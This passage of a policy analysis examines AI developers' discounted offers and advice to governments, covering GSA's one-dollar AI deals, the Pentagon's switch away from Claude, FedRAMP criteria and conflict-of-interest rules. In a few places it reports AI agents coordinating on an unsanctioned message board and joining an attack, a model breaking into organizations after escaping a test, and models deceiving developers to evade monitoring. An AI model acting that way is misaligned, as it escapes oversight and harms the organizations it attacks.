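The closest precedent for the AI developers' offers also began with a cyber emergency. In late 2020 it emerged that, as part of the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers had used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from federal agencies. Microsoft included its advanced security tools only in its most expensive government license, the G5. Many federal employees had the cheaper G3, which lacked features that might have alerted their agencies to the break-in.

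In the summer of 2021, President Biden invited the heads of the largest technology companies to the White House and asked them to help improve cybersecurity. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave agencies its G5 security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them.

In 2024 ProPublica published an investigation of the offer, based partly on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on it. Microsoft had tried for years to sell agencies the G5, but they had balked because its retail price was nearly 60% higher than the G3's and they already bought similar tools from other vendors. One former sales leader called the offer a "golden window", and two others compared it to a drug dealer's free samples.

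Microsoft had recently offered agencies a free one-year trial of a tool for investigating attacks, but few had taken it up. So when it offered the free G5 upgrades, its consultants worked inside the agencies, set up the products and trained the staff. Former salespeople said this was meant to make the upgrades "sticky". A Microsoft vice president asked his team to forecast which customers would be paying for the G5 when the free period ended. The salespeople also expected the upgrades to increase agencies' use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which charges by usage.

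Every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, started paying for the G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023, according to the former salespeople. Many civilian agencies upgraded too. At retail prices, an agency that had been paying $100 a year for a G3 license would pay almost $160. It could recover some of the increase by canceling other vendors' security products, as Microsoft's salespeople urged. One upgrade could replace half a dozen vendors, but an agency that canceled those contracts would have fewer suppliers to turn to at the next renewal.

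Microsoft said its only goal was to meet an urgent request from the administration. It said agencies were free to use other vendors and had never promised to buy anything. Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, said customers kept the upgrades because they performed well. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the department went ahead because it knew the product worked.

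Satisfied customers and locked-in customers would both have renewed, so the renewals don't show which they were. It would help to know whether agencies seriously considered other suppliers at renewal. The Defense Department told ProPublica that it had tested several vendors' products, but declined to say whose. Some of ProPublica's sources also had a stake. One former salesman, for example, now works for Trellix, a competitor that lost federal business. Still, the request for forecasts is fairly strong evidence that Microsoft expected revenue, because a company wouldn't normally plan its revenue around a donation.

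The offer also bypassed the usual competition. Contractors generally can't give gifts to agencies they want to sell to. Microsoft provided the consulting under written agreements that it wouldn't be paid, and treated the free software as a 100% discount on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the software might still count as an illegal gift, though he knew of no earlier case that used his interpretation.

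Agencies had reason to accept Microsoft's offer, which gave them security tools they lacked soon after a serious attack. But it also made them more dependent on Microsoft, whose security lapses Chinese hackers exploited in 2023 to read senior officials' email. Agencies could have asked for the renewal price in writing and set a date for comparing alternatives.

In 2024 Microsoft offered rural hospitals a free year of the private-sector equivalent of its G5 government license. OpenAI's $1 billion program for frontline defenders is similar. OpenAI may have better intentions than the former salespeople attributed to Microsoft, but when the subsidy ends, a utility that accepted its help will face much the same choice between paying for the product and giving it up.

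### The one-dollar deals

In August 2025, GSA arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 per agency, and Google's Gemini for $0.47 (Bell, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, 2025). Each deal lasted a year and was part of OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates directly with software makers on behalf of the whole government. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026).

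Ask Sage, a rival AI platform, filed a protest against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals within days. It said the $1 paid for the chat interface, while agencies would have to pay regular fees for access to the secure models, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Ask Sage was competing with products that cost almost nothing, so it had a strong incentive to complain.

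The three companies handled the end of the cheap year differently:

| Product | Price from August 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | From October 2026 to the end of 2028, 50% off usage, with no license fee or minimum order |
| Claude | $1 per agency | A one-month extension, then 40% off usage, with no minimum purchase |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Two extensions, the second to February 28, 2027 |

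The details come from *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

Google's deal also includes 20% off the list price of its cloud services. If agencies build on Google's cloud while Gemini is nearly free, Google could make its money from cloud services instead, as Microsoft's salespeople hoped to do with Azure. Google's distributor says customers must renew at a per-user price when the offer ends.

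Paying by usage makes it easier for an agency to leave, since it can stop using the product, but it makes the bill harder to predict. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Forrester that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. If 9,500 of an agency's employees each used $5 worth of AI a month and another 500 who run long coding tasks each used $200 worth, the agency would pay $73,750 a month with OpenAI's discount, about two-thirds of it for the 500. That comes to $885,000 a year, whereas a year earlier the whole agency could have had ChatGPT for $1.

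#### How much the government saved

GSA says OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, roughly $1.4 billion of it through agreements that gave some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. GSA doesn't say what price it compared the deals with.

The AI savings come to $400 per employee with access. At OpenAI's usual license fee of $15 a month, a year of licenses for all 3.5 million would have cost $630 million, so GSA must have used a higher price, included usage charges, or counted several products for the same employee. Not every employee with access uses the products, either. OpenAI reports a little over 1 million government users, including state and local employees. If agencies would have bought licenses for only a quarter of their staff without the discount, the true saving would be nearer $350 million than $1.4 billion.

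A GSA official said the total might be too low because some agencies used the OneGov prices to bargain for better deals of their own, according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026). GSA could settle most of the uncertainty about the total by publishing its calculation.

Actual spending is even harder to find. In May 2026 the federal spending database listed only one contract with Anthropic, worth $18,960, from the State Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The company had also been awarded a Pentagon contract with a ceiling of $200 million, but that figure doesn't show how much the Pentagon has paid. Agencies buy much of their software through resellers, so the listing probably leaves out some spending on Anthropic's products.

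#### Is this buying-in?

Buying-in means offering a price below cost to win a contract and expecting to recover the loss later. The Federal Acquisition Regulation warns officials about it. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who welcomed GSA's revised AI clause, argued in March 2026 that the OneGov prices carry the same risk. The low price makes the purchase look safe, she wrote, but agencies later face problems such as dependence on the product and a weaker position in negotiations. In a later George Mason University webinar reported by FedScoop, she said that the deals may not lock agencies in technically but already do so through habit, and that she would weep if someone told her to destroy her own Claude account.

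The companies' intentions are harder to know here than in Microsoft's case, because no insiders have described them. Nobody outside the companies knows whether $1 covered the cost of serving an agency, though it is hard to imagine that it did. GSA has said that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchase, and a cheap trial is a sensible way to do that. A NASA procurement official said the deals had helped the agency to "prove value".

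Tillipman also predicted that agencies would lose their bargaining power at renewal. So far they have done better. OpenAI and Anthropic could have demanded full price from customers who had come to rely on them, but both offered large discounts within seven weeks of each other, most likely because agencies had three similar assistants to choose from. However, a developer that expected to profit from lock-in might also keep prices low until 2028, when agencies will have built far more on its product. A GSA official said that prices will "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026).

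OpenAI's new agreement has some terms that make leaving easier. Agencies don't have to order a minimum amount or commit to spending anything, and they can buy through several routes. But OpenAI sets the list price, so unless the contract also limits that price, the company could charge agencies more while keeping the 50% discount. GSA's announcement doesn't cover prices after December 2028, or what happens to an agency's agents and saved work if the agency leaves.

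### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The best evidence on replacing a frontier model comes from the Pentagon, which had to replace Anthropic's Claude. Claude was the first frontier model to run on classified American military networks and was part of Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply chain risk.

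A judge halted the wider order in March, so civilian agencies could return to Claude. The Pentagon's ban continued under a separate law, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Most people who knew the systems expected the change to be slow and painful. Just before the order, an administration official said that rival models were "just behind" for specialized government uses (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18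 months (Reuters, carried by Air Force Times).

The Pentagon's move off Anthropic's AI went faster than that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10. He said the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). On October 11, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

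The whole change therefore took a little over seven months. That is quick for a product so deep in classified systems, but the Pentagon had two unusual advantages that a state agency with five IT staff would not have had. It was carrying out a presidential order, and within hours of the ban OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on classified networks.

The switch also required more work than the schedule suggests. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers stood to lose agents they had built to sift data. Others delayed switching because they were still using Claude or expected the dispute to end. Nobody has published a total cost, and in May the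 Congressional Research Service still listed the cost of changing models as a question for Congress to ask.

Michael and Sankar both had reasons to say the switch went well. Michael had led the negotiations that broke down, and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells the platform and advertises it partly on the ability to switch models. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. An IT contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with a personal Claude account at home was worth four hours on government systems, but blamed the missing connections to email and agents, which any model would need.

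Michael sensibly concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever it thought of Anthropic. Maven's users can now choose among models from several companies.

### Are AI models easier to replace than mainframes?

A defender of the cheap deals could argue that the mainframe comparison is out of date. Programs written for one mainframe had to be converted to run on an incompatible one. Language models take instructions in ordinary English, and developers offer access to them in similar ways, so a program built for one model can often use another after small changes. A source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The Pentagon's seven months at least partly support this.

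For chat assistants, the argument is mostly right. An employee who uses ChatGPT to summarize reports can learn to use Gemini in a few days, and agencies that have both can compare them. The remaining obstacle is mainly habit, which can still matter because staff who lose a tool they like may use their personal accounts instead, putting government data at risk. FedScoop cites a survey in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organization hadn't approved.

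The argument is weaker for agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent that processes benefit claims needs access to the claims database, permission to change records, and tests of how it handles unusual cases. If the agency changes the model inside it, the access and permissions may carry over, but someone has to repeat the tests because every model makes its own kinds of mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that military staff who had learned to catch Claude's errors would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

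Kahn also said that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than like an agent that could act freely. The Pentagon's experience is therefore evidence about replacing a chatbot, which is easier than replacing an agent. As agencies give agents more work, a forced switch in 2028 could easily take longer than the one in 2026.

Some security tools lock agencies in less than others. A tool that scans software for flaws should be easy to replace, because an agency can run two scanners on the same code and compare the results. AISLE's scanner can run on many companies' models, so its customers depend on AISLE but not on any one model developer.

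Products that watch for intruders are much closer to Microsoft's G5. They connect to logins, laptops and servers across the whole organization, and staff learn to read their alerts. An agency that removes one before its replacement is working properly leaves itself exposed, which is a strong reason to put off the change. Trusted access programs could also make switching harder, since a defender whom OpenAI has vetted would presumably have to be vetted again to get Anthropic's strongest cyber model.

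Agencies can also depend on a supplier because nobody else sells anything as good. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that soon after the President's order, some agencies were testing Anthropic's Mythos, and the White House had begun to make peace with the company, partly because its best models were too powerful to ignore. Such dependence has tended to pass quickly, as it did when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos. An agency that wants the best model should therefore sign a short contract and avoid building systems that work only with that model.

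A small water utility would probably find it hardest to change suppliers. It may have only one person who looks after its computers, and if OpenAI's trainers taught that person security on OpenAI's product, they would have to start again with a new supplier. The utility would be in a stronger position if the help came as money it could spend on any supplier's product.

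## Tests for a proposal, applied to two real ones

A water utility that gets its help as money, to spend with any supplier, is safe from lock-in whatever the donor intended. Officials can judge most advice from AI developers in the same way, by looking at the terms and the evidence and leaving the author's motives alone. Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Can someone without a stake check the claim? One passed independent test moves a buyer's belief much further than a recommendation the seller would make anyway.
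2. Would the advice stand if a rival or a free tool supplied the product? Plain fuzzing found more than half of the flaws that DARPA planted for its contest.
3. Does the proposal bind its author, or cost the author anything? A seller whose product doesn't work can't afford to promise a large enough penalty.
4. Did the author compare a cheaper remedy? Insurers' data link ordinary controls, such as automatic secure settings, to fewer incidents.
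5. Is the cost of leaving known and capped? Every Defense Department customer that took Microsoft's free security upgrade ended up paying for it.
6. Does a relaxed rule keep later checks, and does it expire? FedRAMP approved a Microsoft service it couldn't properly assess because agencies already depended on it.
7. Do parties with opposed interests agree? Rival advisers help officials most when, whatever the truth is, one of them gains by revealing it.

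A proposal can fail four of these tests and still be right, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. A failed test is mostly useful to an official for deciding what to ask for next. The table applies the tests to OpenAI's FedRAMP request and the August 2026 letter as the companies wrote them, and does not cover what anyone did later.

| Test | OpenAI's FedRAMP request | August 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
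| Someone without a stake can check it | Partly. FedRAMP's records can show how long approvals take, but nobody has measured whether the extra months protect data. | Partly. AISI has found that models are getting better at attacking, but there is little independent evidence that AI defenses help a small utility. |
| Holds for a rival's product or a free tool | No. A firm that builds on another company's model couldn't use the faster path. | Mostly. The signatories favor no single supplier, but they ask for AI even where free tools might do. |
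| Binds or costs its author | Partly. Suppliers would fix the flaws that testers found and keep up monitoring, but would owe nothing extra if data leaked. | No. The signatories name no sums, deadlines or penalties. |
| Compares a cheaper remedy | No. Lehane didn't consider more reviewers, or trials on harmless data. | Partly. The signatories tell every organization to fix basic weaknesses, but not whether public money should go there first. |
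| Cost of leaving is known and capped | No. Lehane didn't say how an agency would get out after a trial. | No. The signatories don't discuss prices after subsidized access ends. |
| Relaxed rule keeps checks and expires | Half. Monitoring would continue, but the waiver has no end date. | Mostly doesn't apply. The signatories want faster trusted access and don't say which vetting should stay. |
| Opposed interests agree | On speed, yes, since agencies and cloud companies both complained of delays. On the model ranking, no, since it shuts out the firms with most reason to object. | Partly. Banks and rival developers signed, but most of the vendors sell AI security products. |

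### The criteria for a faster FedRAMP

Lehane suggested six criteria for the faster path, but only two of them, a SOC 2 audit and a penetration test, directly measure how well a company protects data. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm reports on controls that the company itself has described. One version covers the design of the controls on a single date, and the other covers whether they worked over several months. Lehane didn't say which he meant.

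The penetration test is probably the best of the six, because somebody tries to break in. But the company would choose and pay the testers, and would probably decide which systems they could attack. FedRAMP has had this problem with the firms that assess cloud services. According to ProPublica, it encouraged them to tell its reviewers in confidence what they were unwilling to put in their official reports. Agencies could improve Lehane's version cheaply by approving the scope of the test and having the testers send their full report straight to FedRAMP.

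Lehane also wanted a company to have approval under the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). This addresses a real danger, since a foreign government can pressure a company it controls. His separate criterion of US incorporation adds very little, because a foreign company can usually register an American subsidiary within days, and an American company can give people abroad access to its systems. Microsoft, for example, used engineers based in China to service Justice Department cloud systems, and department officials learned of it from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft says it had told the department earlier, though it left the engineers out of its written security plan. It has since ended the practice. Applying the criterion to parent companies would exclude Mistral, a French developer, however good its security was.

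The fifth criterion, a facility clearance for classified work, is a strange requirement for a faster way to sell office software, because Lehane wrote in the same submission that getting one can take a year or longer. A company also needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it. Long-standing defense contractors already have clearances. If the government had also granted Lehane's request for quicker clearances for frontier labs, OpenAI would have had a faster way to meet the slowest of its own criteria, while a small security firm would have had to wait.

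The requirement for a top-20 model would have favored the fewest companies. In March 2025 the American companies with the best chance were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If a ranking counts each model separately, a developer with four strong models can fill four of the 20 places. Chinese developers would have taken several more places, even though the foreign-ownership criterion would have barred them from the path.

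At the time, the requirement would probably also have shut out much of what Microsoft sold, because its Copilot assistants ran largely on OpenAI's models. Agencies could already use some of those models through Microsoft's government cloud, so the faster path would have helped OpenAI sell to agencies directly, in competition with Microsoft, its largest partner.

The ranking doesn't measure security, and it is an unreliable measure of quality. The leading models were scoring around 90% on MMLU, the exam Lehane suggested, so about a point could separate the 20th model from the 30th. A company could also lose its place within months because others had released newer models, even if it handled data the same way as before.

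Agencies' own needs are a better guide than multiple-choice exam scores to which products deserve scarce review time. Lehane could have defended the ranking as a way to allocate that time, which is a fair goal, but FedRAMP relied on agencies' demand when it chose which AI services to prioritize. It also required single sign-on (one login that the agency controls), permissions based on an employee's role, and a standard way to create and remove accounts automatically, which at least affect who can see government data. FedRAMP adopted neither the ranking nor the incorporation requirement.

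The early results of FedRAMP's new process suggest which companies the ranking would have put at a disadvantage. Will reported that Filevine, which makes software for lawyers, and Flock Safety, best known for its license plate cameras, had earned pilot certifications by November 2026. Neither develops a leading general-purpose model. Nearly 100 more products had started the process.

Lehane's temporary waiver also turned out to be less necessary than he suggested. FedRAMP's public listing shows ChatGPT as certified from January 9, 2026, presumably at the lower level OpenAI first applied for. OpenAI got that certification without a waiver, less than five months after the AI priority took effect. The government had been considering a faster process before OpenAI asked for one. An earlier draft, FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*, would have fast-tracked up to three kinds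 of new technology at a time and let officials move on to another kind once they had approved three products of one.

Officials who judged each part of the request separately would have kept the speed, the penetration test and the continuous monitoring. They would have dropped the ranking, the incorporation rule and, for ordinary office work, the clearance. They could have kept the waiver as a small trial with an end date. OpenAI would have received much of what it asked for, without the parts that helped it against its competitors.

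### What the August signatories asked of governments

The August letter contains five requests to governments, and they deserve different answers. For each, the middle column shows the closest request the signatories made of companies.

| Request to governments | Asked of companies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate defense and share threat intelligence | Share threat assessments, tools and tested playbooks | Accept. It helps whatever an agency buys. |
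| Fund cyber defense, starting with services that lack staff or money | "Significant funding", with no amount | Accept if recipients can spend it on staff and basic controls. |
| Speed up the expansion of trusted access programs | Responsible access to models | Accept for makers of software and equipment, and keep the vetting. |
| Give hospitals, water utilities and local governments defensive AI, authorized testing and hands-on support | Training and hands-on support | Accept the support. Test the AI first. |
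| Impose costs on attackers | Make AI agents traceable and accountable | Too vague to judge. |

The signatories did not commit to anything in the middle column. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* noted that nobody had specified which signatories would provide the funding and support, or when. Some signatories connected the appeal to products they already sold. The password company 1Password, for example, pointed to its integrations with AI tools. A week later, OpenAI did commit $1 billion, but that commitment did not bind the other signatories.

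**Sharing threat intelligence** is the easiest request to accept because officials can see it working without buying anything. On August 18, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). The attackers had disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. A water utility could act on that warning with the staff and software it already had.

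But such warnings need staff to write them, and *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cut about a third of CISA's staff in 2025. The signatories didn't ask for the government to rehire some of them, though that might be the cheapest way to strengthen the channels they care about.

Companies can share information in a form that outsiders can check. The day before the letter, OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack alongside an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Officials should ask for an independent assessment like this whenever a developer offers them threat intelligence about its own models.

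**Trusted access.** Developers run these programs and could expand them themselves, so it's odd to ask governments to do it. The request makes more sense if the signatories worried that officials would hold up access, as the government did when it blocked one of Anthropic's models. The emphasis on supply chains is the most useful part, because a company that makes pump controllers can fix a flaw for every utility that uses them. A government that helps speed up access should find out which checks on users it would be speeding up.

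**Defensive AI for hospitals and utilities.** This request passes the fewest tests, since it names a type of product and the evidence for small buyers is thin. It also sends the help through "trusted security providers and partners", which describes many of the signatories. John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that secures industrial devices, accepted the technical premise but told SiliconANGLE that the pace of repair in critical infrastructure is "glacial". Operators have to negotiate maintenance windows, and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. Gallagher also compared a developer that keeps releasing stronger models while warning of disaster to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". The comparison has some force, but hospitals and utilities still need defenses, and Gallagher's company sells them too.

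**Penalties for attackers.** Governments can indict and sanction criminals, and few people would object. The signatories didn't say what should happen when the attacker is a company's own model that has escaped from a test, although this had just happened to two of them.

The signatories did propose a good way to measure progress, in which security companies would track how many organizations they have protected, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether fixes work. But nobody promised to publish the results. A government could make publication a condition of any money it spends on AI defenses, and the signatories would find that awkward to refuse.

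The list of signatories is also selective. OpenAI later invited more organizations to sign and said that submissions were subject to approval. An official can therefore see who agreed, but not who declined, who had reservations, or whether OpenAI turned anybody away. Better evidence for the urgency came two months before the letter, when the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote in a joint statement, quoted by Crellin, that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Those governments don't sell AI defenses. Their warning supports acting quickly, but it doesn't show which defenses to buy.

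### A proposal that would burden its author

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, four months before the leak of the draft bill that was supposed to put it into law. The framework covers developers' duties and public spending on defenses against biological and cyber attacks. If Congress adopted the duties, Anthropic would have to obey them.

The duties would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (ten trillion trillion) and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are far above these thresholds. A startup that trained an enormous model but earned $200 million and spent $600 million on research would have no duties. This is fairly strong evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic wants safety rules to hold back small rivals. The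 suspicion would be more reasonable if Congress later replaced all of these thresholds with a test of what a model can do, an option Anthropic raises for the computing threshold.

A covered developer would have to:

- publish a report at least every six months on the risks of its models in biology, hacking, loss of control and automated research
- give an outside evaluator the unredacted report and access to its most capable models, and let the evaluator publish disagreements
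- report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days
- certify every year that it has followed its own safety framework

Penalties would grow with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue. Following the rules wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. OpenAI's 2025 submission, by contrast, proposed protecting companies from liability if they cooperated voluntarily.

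The burden on Anthropic is smaller than the list suggests, because it already publishes much of this material. Large rivals that publish less would have to change more. A proposed duty is a weaker signal when the company proposing it already does most of what it requires.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When one of Anthropic's models broke into three organizations that summer, nobody reported an injury or stolen weights, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the break-ins under its own proposal. OpenAI's case is less clear, because agents that coordinate on an unsanctioned message board might count as deceiving their developer. Anthropic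 wrote the definition before it knew about either event, so there's no reason to suspect it left the gap deliberately, but Congress should close it.

The cyber spending that Anthropic recommends is close to what critics of the August letter wanted. Anthropic asked governments to pay for engineers who would visit water utilities, school districts and rural electric cooperatives. The engineers would start by listing the equipment, installing updates promptly, and taking industrial systems off the internet with data diodes, devices that let data out and nothing back in. AI companies earn nothing from data diodes. Anthropic also proposed a reserve of spare relays and controllers for grid and water operators whose equipment an attack has destroyed. Officials can give this advice a lot of weight, and it weakens the idea that an AI developer would never recommend measures that don't profit it. Two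 months later Anthropic signed a letter that left out the diodes and the spare parts, perhaps because more than 100 companies had to agree on the wording.

Some of Anthropic's other recommendations would help it more. Developers would get legal protection when they share information with each other. Infrastructure operators, who are potential customers, would face binding schedules for installing updates. Researchers doing public work on new security methods, such as mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly, would have to show that it adds value beyond what frontier models can already do. That last condition may stop researchers from wasting money, but it also makes Anthropic's kind of product the standard that alternatives must exceed.

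A company's bill can be weaker than its policy framework, as Anthropic's October draft showed. In June Anthropic wrote that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal rules met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. It suggested licensing evaluators, rating them, and assigning the best ones to developers at random. The October draft let evaluators certify themselves and would still have overridden some state laws, so officials who judged Anthropic by the framework alone would have overrated the bill.

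### Rules that already cover conflicted advice

Governments have long had rules for advisers who might profit from their own advice, but these mostly cover people officials have hired or formally brought together.

In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) limits what a contractor can sell after helping an agency decide what to buy. Under the FAR's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), a company that writes complete specifications for an existing product can't then supply that product for a reasonable time, at least as long as the first production contract. In one of the rule's examples, an agency pays Company A to write the requirements for a data system and must then exclude the company from the first hardware purchase. Otherwise the company could write requirements that only its own products meet.

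The rule has several exceptions. Companies may help with specifications as industry representatives if officials supervise the work. A company that helped write a work statement (the description of the job) may still bid if at least one other contractor helped write it. An agency head can also waive the rule in writing.

If the General Services Administration paid OpenAI to write the requirements for an AI security tool, OpenAI generally couldn't compete for the contract. If OpenAI put the same requirements in a policy paper and officials copied them, the rule probably wouldn't apply. The rule covers material that leads "directly, predictably, and without delay" to a work statement, so it might apply to a company that gave an agency a finished draft. A submission to a White House consultation is much less direct, and a letter from more than 100 companies would have a good claim to the exception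 for cases where several contractors are involved.

In 2022 Congress ordered an update to the rules after a public outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. A proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would move the rules to another part of the FAR but wouldn't extend them to policy papers. The government has since begun to rewrite the whole Regulation, and agencies have been working from interim versions, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*. The March 2026 wording may therefore change.

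Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, an agency that sets up a committee of outsiders to advise it must usually give the committee a charter, balance its members' points of view, announce its meetings in advance, and open most of them to the public. The Act covers only groups, so it doesn't apply when a company sends in advice on its own initiative or when an official asks several executives for their individual opinions. It might not apply to the coordination hub that OpenAI proposed either, because the regulations exclude groups whose work is mainly operational, and trading warnings about attacks is operational. But agreeing on a shared account of the threat for officials to act on looks much more like advice. Agency lawyers should settle whether the Act applies to the hub before its first meeting.

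The EU's rules apply to conversations before a particular purchase. Under its 2014 procurement directive, a public body may ask suppliers for advice before it opens a tender, provided this doesn't distort competition. If one of those suppliers then bids, the public body must give the other bidders the relevant information and enough time to prepare. It can exclude the supplier only if nothing else would keep the tender fair, and only after giving the supplier a chance to show that its involvement didn't harm competition. A general policy paper isn't part of any tender, so these rules don't cover it either.

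The European remedy would be easy to borrow, however. An agency that takes criteria from a company's paper could publish which ones it took and from whom, then give other suppliers 30 days to object. For the FedRAMP request, the agency could have disclosed in one sentence that the top-20 requirement came from a company with a top-20 model. Small firms that build on other companies' models would probably then have noticed the problem.

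### What the tests cost

Testing takes time, and attackers can act quickly. CrowdStrike found that attackers used 88% of newly published attack demonstrations within 48 hours in the first half of 2026, SiliconANGLE reported. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, but even half that share would be alarming.

Whether an official should buy a defense now or test it first depends on how likely the official thinks it is to work. Suppose an AI defense for 1,000 utilities costs $50 million a year and, if it works, prevents 25 breaches a year that would have cost $4 million each. The official could buy it now for a full year, or spend three months and $1 million on a trial that shows for certain whether it works, then buy it for the remaining nine months only if it does. If the official thinks it has a 50% chance of working, buying now gains nothing on average, while testing first gains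 about $18 million. At 90%, buying now gains $40 million and testing first gains about $33 million. The two choices are equal at about 78%.

A large software maker considering a scanning tool may already be above that line. A state considering an AI intrusion detector for small utilities is well below it. Real trials also rarely settle a question as neatly as this one does, and the state can do useful work while it waits, such as installing updates. Most of the seven questions cause little delay. Asking for a renewal price or an end date takes an email, and only the independent check is likely to take months.

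A bigger danger is that officials reject good advice because of who gave it. Asking whether a proposal goes against its author's interests is especially unfair to advisers with nothing at stake. A professor who recommends backups risks nothing by it, but the advice is still good. Officials should ask that question only when the adviser stands to gain.

The existing rule should face the same tests as the proposal to change it. In March 2025 the old FedRAMP process would have done badly on them, since nobody knew what it cost or whether its extra months protected data. An official who tested only Lehane's request, and not the process he complained about, would have been biased toward the status quo.

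Companies will also learn to pass these tests. They can pay for a study by a respectable institute, find one critic willing to sign, or cap the price of a license that is already free while raising the price of usage. The independent check is the weakest spot because whoever pays the checker has some influence, as Microsoft's assessors showed. Officials can protect it by choosing the checker themselves and changing the test from year to year.

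Tests of contract terms are harder to fake. If OpenAI learned that officials always ask for a renewal price and an end date, and included both only to get its next proposal approved, the agency would still have them in writing.
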